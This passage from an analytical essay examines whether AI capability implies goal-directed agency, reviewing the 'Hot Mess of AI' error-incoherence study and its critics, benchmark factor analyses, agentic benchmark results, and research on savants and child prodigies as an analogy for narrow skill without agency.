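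Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher now at Anthropic, has argued that intelligence may make behaviour less coherent. People are the cleverest animals, yet they often undermine their own plans, and he called us a "hot mess". He suggested that fears of a superintelligent AI single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal assume a coherence that such an AI may not have.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested a version of this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent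 pattern.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. The difficulty of those questions could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were much more inconsistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

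The results on model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers interpret this to mean that, as networks get larger, they learn the right goal faster than they learn to pursue it steadily.

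They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics have raised three good objections:

- *The measure ignores how large the errors are.* RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever fails, but almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent.
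- *Most of the experiments on size don't show larger models becoming less coherent.* RobertM notes that coherence stayed the same or improved in most of them.
- *The effect of long reasoning may come from the questions.* *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only a few answers to a question look plausible, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model made them.

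In a reply, the paper's team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, which is closer to whether errors agree across repeated attempts. They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI.

The most important objection is that an agent's successes are at least as good evidence of its goals as its failures are. A travel assistant that gets its user home 98 times in 100, and fails in a different way each of the other two times, is pursuing a goal effectively even though most of its error is variance. The study is decent evidence that long chains of reasoning make errors less predictable, but it doesn't show that capable systems have weaker goals.

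Hägele and colleagues also argue that very few possible systems act as optimisers, so AI shouldn't be expected to become one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Developers are now putting considerable effort into training systems to finish long tasks. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that agency will appear by accident, but it doesn't weaken the commercial claim.

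### Do AI abilities rise together?

If capability and agency are closely linked, models that score high on tests of knowledge and reasoning should also do well on tests that require many actions in sequence. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and for reading and writing.

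Those tests consisted of questions with marked answers, so they had little to do with agency. Epoch AI, a research organisation, included agentic tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Models again differed mainly in general capability, but they also differed along a second dimension. At one end were models that were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at mathematics and vision, and at the other were models with the opposite profile. The dimension is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first kind.

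*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes an attempt to measure components of agency directly, using simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. The researchers compared models' results on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software faults. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These figures are preliminary and cover only the most successful tests, so they probably overstate how well such tests would predict the scores of new models.

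Together these analyses suggest that agentic skill mostly rises with general capability but can also vary separately. They don't explain why the two rise together. Companies use similar methods, and newer models have usually had more training of every kind, including training as agents, so agentic skill would rise with general capability even if neither required the other. A better test would train some copies of one model on long tasks and others on equally hard questions with short answers, then check whether the second group also became more persistent.

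### Agents with uneven skills

Performance on long tasks has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

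All three claims would predict this, so it doesn't favour the necessity claim over the others. Companies were trying to build better agents throughout that year. The index also measures whether the finished work is good enough, so part of the rise may come from better drawing or programming with no change in persistence. And each project comes with a client's instructions, so a high score shows skill at pursuing someone else's goal.

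The same systems are still much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

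A system can pursue a goal persistently without having every skill the goal might call for, so the 25% doesn't show that these systems aren't really agents. A decorator who keeps phoning suppliers until one can deliver the right paint is pursuing a goal, even if she can't wire a socket. An agent that writes poor code for serving models, tests it, finds a fault and tries again is also pursuing a goal.

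Agents may have a low success rate because they give up too early, in which case the gap would partly be a gap in agency. Monitoring a training run may also need less planning than writing new code. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the approach Everitt and colleagues used could. OpenAI would have to test each skill a job needs separately, then compare what its agents achieve on the whole job with what those skills should allow.

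## The argument from human islands to machines, premise by premise

Savants seem to support the idea that AI could become extremely capable without becoming an agent. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some people combine extreme skill in one field with low general ability.
2. Their goal-directedness is weak, and so is their model of the world.
3. Extreme narrow skill is itself the cause of this weakness.
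4. The same cause operates in AI systems.

If all four premises were true, AI systems with superhuman narrow skill would tend to have little agency. One savant is enough to show that exceptional narrow skill can occur with little agency, but showing that it usually does requires comparing savants with other people. Applying the pattern to machines also requires a cause that people and machines share.

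### How researchers find savants

Some people, such as the pianist Leslie Lemke, combine great skill with low general ability. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is present but another that usually accompanies it is weak or absent.

But researchers select savants for the contrast between their exceptional skill and their weaker abilities elsewhere. Studies of savants exclude a brilliant pianist who also does well at everything else, so they can't show whether general ability helps people develop exceptional skill.

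The definition of a skill can determine whether autistic people who have one show higher or lower IQs than those who don't. In the laboratory tests by Meilleur and colleagues, those with a peak had IQs about 15 points lower than those without one, largely because a peak meant a score well above the person's own IQ, which is easier to achieve when that IQ is low. Those with a talent that parents reported, and that also stood out for the person's age, had IQs about 10 points higher than those without one.

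Selection by contrast can be misleading. Suppose that musical skill and general ability both follow a bell curve, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5. People in the top 1% for music would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in music and half as far above it, 1.33, in general ability, which is an IQ of 120.

Among people exactly 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in music, general ability averages 1.33 standard deviations above the population mean, with a spread of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. An IQ of 70 is 2 standard deviations below the population mean, which puts it 3.85 of these smaller standard deviations below this group's average. About 6 in 100,000 people in the group would therefore have an IQ of 70 or less.

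The table extends the calculation to everyone above a given standard.

| Standard of musical skill | Average general ability (standard deviations above the mean) | Share with an IQ of 70 or less | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.33 | 7 in 100,000 | 5,700 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 1.2 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.98 | 0.25 in 100,000 | 2 |

In this imaginary world, the best musicians are usually well above average in general ability, but thousands of people still have a top 1% skill and an IQ of 70 or less. A researcher who advertised for them could fill a book with genuine case studies.

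Whether real cases are more common than this depends partly on how rare a skill must be to count as "prodigious". Bennett (2013), a doctoral thesis on autistic children with savant skills, puts the number of prodigious savants reported over the past century at fewer than 100. That is unremarkable if "prodigious" means one person in a thousand, but surprisingly many if it means one in ten thousand. Many cases must also go unreported, and genetic conditions and brain injuries put more people at the low end of general ability than a bell curve predicts.

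Studies that don't start from savants are a better guide to how skill and general ability are usually related. In Bennett and Heaton's survey, about 5% of people with a special skill had an intellectual disability, compared with 10% of those without a special skill. Larger surveys also link skill with higher IQ. These surveys cover mostly modest skills, but they don't suggest that skill usually comes with low general ability, even among autistic people.

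### What the high rate in autism suggests

Savant skills seem to be far more common in autism than in other developmental conditions. Bennett compares Rimland's figure of 9.8% for autistic children with 0.06% for people with intellectual disability in general, a ratio of about 160 to 1. The first figure comes from parents and the second from institutions, so the true ratio could be very different.

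The standard for counting something as a skill matters as much as the method. In the imaginary world above, about 3 in 100,000 people with an IQ of 70 or less are in the top 1% for music, but about 640 in 100,000 are in the top sixth, roughly the level that Howlin's team required on part of an IQ test. Anyone who checks several fields at that level will find a skill in a few per cent of these people by chance alone. Many autistic people also have average or high IQs, which makes a good score less surprising.

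Even so, the rate in autism is probably higher than chance can explain, since the laboratory peaks were also much more common among autistic people than among others. One possible reason is that skill and general ability are less closely related in autistic people. Another is that autism strengthens particular abilities directly, for example through unusually good perception. A third is that it lowers a person's IQ score without affecting the skill.

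The last of these depends partly on how it is measured. *The level and nature of autistic intelligence revisited* compared Wechsler IQs with scores on Raven's visual puzzles in 48 autistic people. The Raven scores were higher on average, but by much less than in earlier studies, and the gap appeared only in people whose Wechsler IQ was below 85. The Wechsler tests may therefore be fairly accurate for most autistic people but least accurate for those with low scores, the group the argument depends on.

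On each of these explanations, autism or something that often accompanies it causes the contrast, and extreme skill does not. This doesn't affect an argument that only needs to show that skill and general ability don't always go together, but it matters a great deal for predicting how AI will behave, because AI systems don't have autism.

### Whether savants lack goals and world models

The experiments give little support to the claim that savants have weak goals and poor world models. In Crane and colleagues' study, savant artists had about as much executive control as non-autistic adults of similar IQ. Several calendar savants had a good model of the calendar, but nobody has measured how well savants model the wider world.

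They can be remarkably persistent. Bennett describes a boy known as A.L. who made a short animated film in two three-hour sessions without losing concentration. Another savant answered 168 calendar questions over two hours, with a ten-minute break taken only for the examiner's sake. James Pullen, a deaf patient with an intellectual disability at an asylum near London, built detailed model ships from parts he made by hand, which is hard to do without keeping to a plan for a long time.

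A defender of the argument could reply that this is persistence within a single activity, whereas agency means coping with varied situations. Peek, who needed his father's help every day, supports the argument better than A.L. does. This reply is reasonable, but many people with low general ability and no special skill also need help every day, so low general ability alone could explain Peek's dependence.

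The fairest test is to compare people who have a skill with similar people who don't. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* compared the social traits of these two groups in a large sample of autistic children. On a questionnaire where a higher score means more difficulty, children with a reported skill averaged 96.0 and the rest averaged 98.8, a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation. The groups did not reliably differ in social motivation, which includes how much a child seeks out other people. Social motivation is only a small part of goal-directedness, and most of these skills were probably not extreme. But if skill replaced other wants, this comparison might have shown some sign of it.

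We also have reason to state this premise carefully. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the idea of the savant deeply problematic, because the stereotype has often been applied to them. Saying that savants have skill without goals goes further than the stereotype, and it rests on weaker evidence than most people would require before saying the same of anyone else.

### Child prodigies

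If extreme skill itself weakened general ability or goal-directedness, it should do so in everyone who has it. Child prodigies are a good test because they reach a professional standard in a demanding field, usually before age ten.

Ruthsatz and Urbach (2012), in *Child prodigy*, gave eight prodigies, aged 7 to 32 when tested, the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. The test combines five scores, each with a population average of 100. One is for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, such as hearing several sentences and then repeating the last word of each. Seven of the prodigies took the whole test. The last column of the table gives the average of their four scores other than working memory.

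| Field | Overall IQ | Working memory | Average of the other four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, then cooking | 140 | 146 | 131 |
| Violin | 129 | 141 | 119 |
| Piano | 142 | 146 | 134 |
| Composing and performing music | 121 | 152 | 116 |
| Violin, especially improvisation | 108 | 149 | 96 |
| Painting | 112 | 138 | 104 |
| Mathematics | 147 | 146 | 136 |

Every prodigy had an exceptional working memory, including the eighth, who took only part of the test because English was not his first language. None had low general ability. Their average IQ of 128 is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 1.98 that the worked example gives for the top 0.01%, but with seven people the match could easily be luck. A later study of 18 prodigies, which Hambrick describes in *What Makes a Prodigy?*, found a similar range of IQs, from 100 to 147, and an average working memory score of 140.

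The violinist who improvises had the most uneven profile. He scored 149 for working memory but 71 for visual-spatial ability, which is lower than about 97% of people. That is a gap of 78 points, or more than five standard deviations. Apart from working memory, his scores were close to average overall, yet he had written the music for three films by 15. So one person's abilities can differ greatly without any general disability.

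The prodigies also pursued goals outside their first field. The boy who turned from music to cooking catered his first event at 11, then organised a staff for ten more jobs that summer, most of them for charity. The painter taught herself from age 13, after seeing a young artist on television, and won a national award 18 months later. Ruthsatz and Urbach report that in every case the child, not the parents, pushed to develop the talent. These accounts came from the parents or the prodigies, who may have preferred to see it that way.

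The sample of prodigies is also biased. The researchers found them through television, the internet and referrals, and a child who can't cope with interviews or concert tours is less likely to appear on television. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate how often extreme skill comes with strong drive, but it does show that the two can occur together. Extreme skill occurs both in people who need daily help and in a boy who could run a catering business, so skill alone can't determine how well someone manages.

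Prodigies are not simply the non-autistic counterpart of savants. Three of the eight prodigies had an autism diagnosis, including the mathematician, who began taking university classes at age eight. On a questionnaire about autistic traits, the prodigies averaged 22.4 overall, against 35.8 for a group of autistic adults and 16.4 for a general comparison group. They scored slightly higher than autistic people only on attention to detail, although *The Mind of the Prodigy*, an article in Scientific American, reports that they scored slightly higher on autistic traits.

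### Autistic people with and without savant skills

Comparing savants with other autistic people better isolates the effect of the skill, because both groups have the same condition. *Comparing the intelligence profiles of savant and nonsavant individuals with autistic disorder* (Bölte and Poustka, 2004) compares their scores on the parts of the Wechsler test. According to Bennett, the savants did best at block design, repeating digits, general knowledge and assembling puzzles, and worst at questions about everyday situations and arranging pictures into a story.

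The two weakest results concern everyday life, but they give the argument less support than they might seem to, because other autistic people often have similar weaknesses. The groups differed reliably on only one part of the test, digit span, in which a person repeats a list of numbers forwards or backwards. The savants did better at it. Bölte and Poustka suggested that savants may have less impaired working memory and executive function than other autistic people.

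Bennett found the same advantage when comparing autistic boys with and without verified skills. On digit span, where the population average is 10, the boys with a skill averaged 16.2 and the others 11.5, although the groups' overall IQs did not reliably differ. The boys with a skill were better at repeating numbers backwards as well as forwards, so their advantage was not just in repeating what they had heard.

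She also gave some of the tests to 17 non-autistic children. On attention and concentration, where the population average is 100, the savants scored 129, the non-autistic children 128, and the other autistic boys 108. The savants and the non-autistic children also had almost identical scores on Raven's puzzles. On these tests, the savants were more like this unusually able group of non-autistic children than like the other autistic boys.

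A good working memory helps a person keep a goal in mind while working through the steps towards it. These results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that a narrow skill weakens goal-directedness. The evidence is weak because most of the boys were skilled with numbers, an earlier study of eight calendar savants found no advantage in digit span, and repeating numbers is very different from planning a day.

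Other evidence makes it unlikely that extreme skill causes general weakness. Bennett cites three studies in which savants with higher IQs had higher levels of skill, the opposite of what we would expect if skill reduced general ability. Hughes and colleagues found that savants have no more social difficulty than other autistic people. In acquired savants, the brain injury or illness comes before the skill, so the injury or illness is a much more plausible cause of their difficulties than the skill.

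Skill would most plausibly cause weakness by taking up time. A child who draws all day has fewer hours to learn how to shop, cook or talk to strangers, and some parents think this happens. But the weakness would then come from the limited hours in a childhood, whereas a company that wants its AI system to learn a second field can buy more computing power.

### Differences between a savant and an AI system

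A savant has a human body and a human upbringing. A child who becomes a savant pianist wants food, avoids pain and learns who is kind long before touching a piano, and still gets hungry as a pianist whether or not hunger improves the playing.

An AI system has only what its training or its programmers put into it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even an octopus, whose mind is very unlike ours, has to move around, find food and mate. AI shares none of these needs, and its makers impose its goals. A savant's mind is much more like any other person's than like an octopus's, let alone a chess program's.

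This difference could mislead us in either direction. Stockfish has no goals outside chess because nothing in its construction gave it any. If a savant had equally little interest in the outside world, we would need a different explanation, since people normally develop such interests without training. On the other hand, developers now train AI agents on long tasks and reward them for finishing, so even if every savant had weak goals, that would give us no reason to expect weak goals in these agents.

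Limited capacity could still be a shared cause of narrow ability in people and machines, since a brain or network that devotes most of its resources to one field would have less left for everything else. This could be true of a small network, but general AI models have become extremely good at mathematics without giving up their other abilities.

Researchers could also test the limited-capacity explanation directly by training networks of several sizes on one field, adding training in others, and checking whether the first skill gets worse or the system becomes less persistent. Nobody can run that experiment on people. Once a supposed cause is clear enough to apply to AI, an experiment on AI will usually be better evidence than another study of savants.

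### What savants add to a pocket calculator

A pocket calculator does long division better than anyone and has no goals, which is enough to show that great skill can exist without them. Savants are a worse example of this narrow point because they have goals.

AlphaFold does a hard task without having goals, so the argument doesn't rest only on long division, which might be too simple to tell us about advanced AI. Savants add little to the case.

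The human cases do add evidence that general learners can have very uneven abilities. A calculator can't learn anything and AlphaFold can learn only about proteins, but a savant can learn language, music and the habits of other people, and still has one ability far above the rest. The improvising violinist is similarly uneven, with a roughly average IQ. People are therefore a better comparison for chatbots and general AI agents than for chess programs, although the argument was meant to be about narrow systems.

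### The conclusions that survive

The evidence from people supports some weaker conclusions. They bear differently on the three claims that might link capability to agency.

- *Some impressive skills don't require high general ability.* Lemke's playing is good evidence of this. It counts against the claim that hard tasks require goals only if that claim covers every hard task, including playing a piece of music. It leaves Soares's version alone, because Soares was writing about long projects that run into unforeseen obstacles.
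- *A person can rely on others for what they can't do alone.* Peek relied on his father, much as the chatbot in the house-building example could have few goals of its own because the builder kept returning to the plan.
- *Control may work better inside one field than outside it.* Crane and colleagues suggested this about savant artists, on weak evidence from nine people. If the same were true of AI, training on long programming tasks might produce a system that persists at programming and gives up easily elsewhere. That would limit the claim that training produces goals, without refuting it.
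- *A high score in one area is a poor guide to the rest.* An evaluator who knew only the violinist's working memory would badly misjudge his visual-spatial ability. An AI system's skill at mathematics might be just as poor a guide to how persistently it pursues a goal, so evaluators need to test the two separately.

The suggestion about control is the easiest to check. Researchers could train an AI agent on long tasks in one field, then give it tasks in another field that it has the skills to complete, such as rebooking a trip after a cancelled flight. If it kept trying in the first field but not in the second, its agency would be specific to the first field, like an island of ability.

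Evidence about savants doesn't affect the claim that companies will build agents because customers want them. A company deciding whether to sell an AI that can book holidays will look at what people will pay for it.
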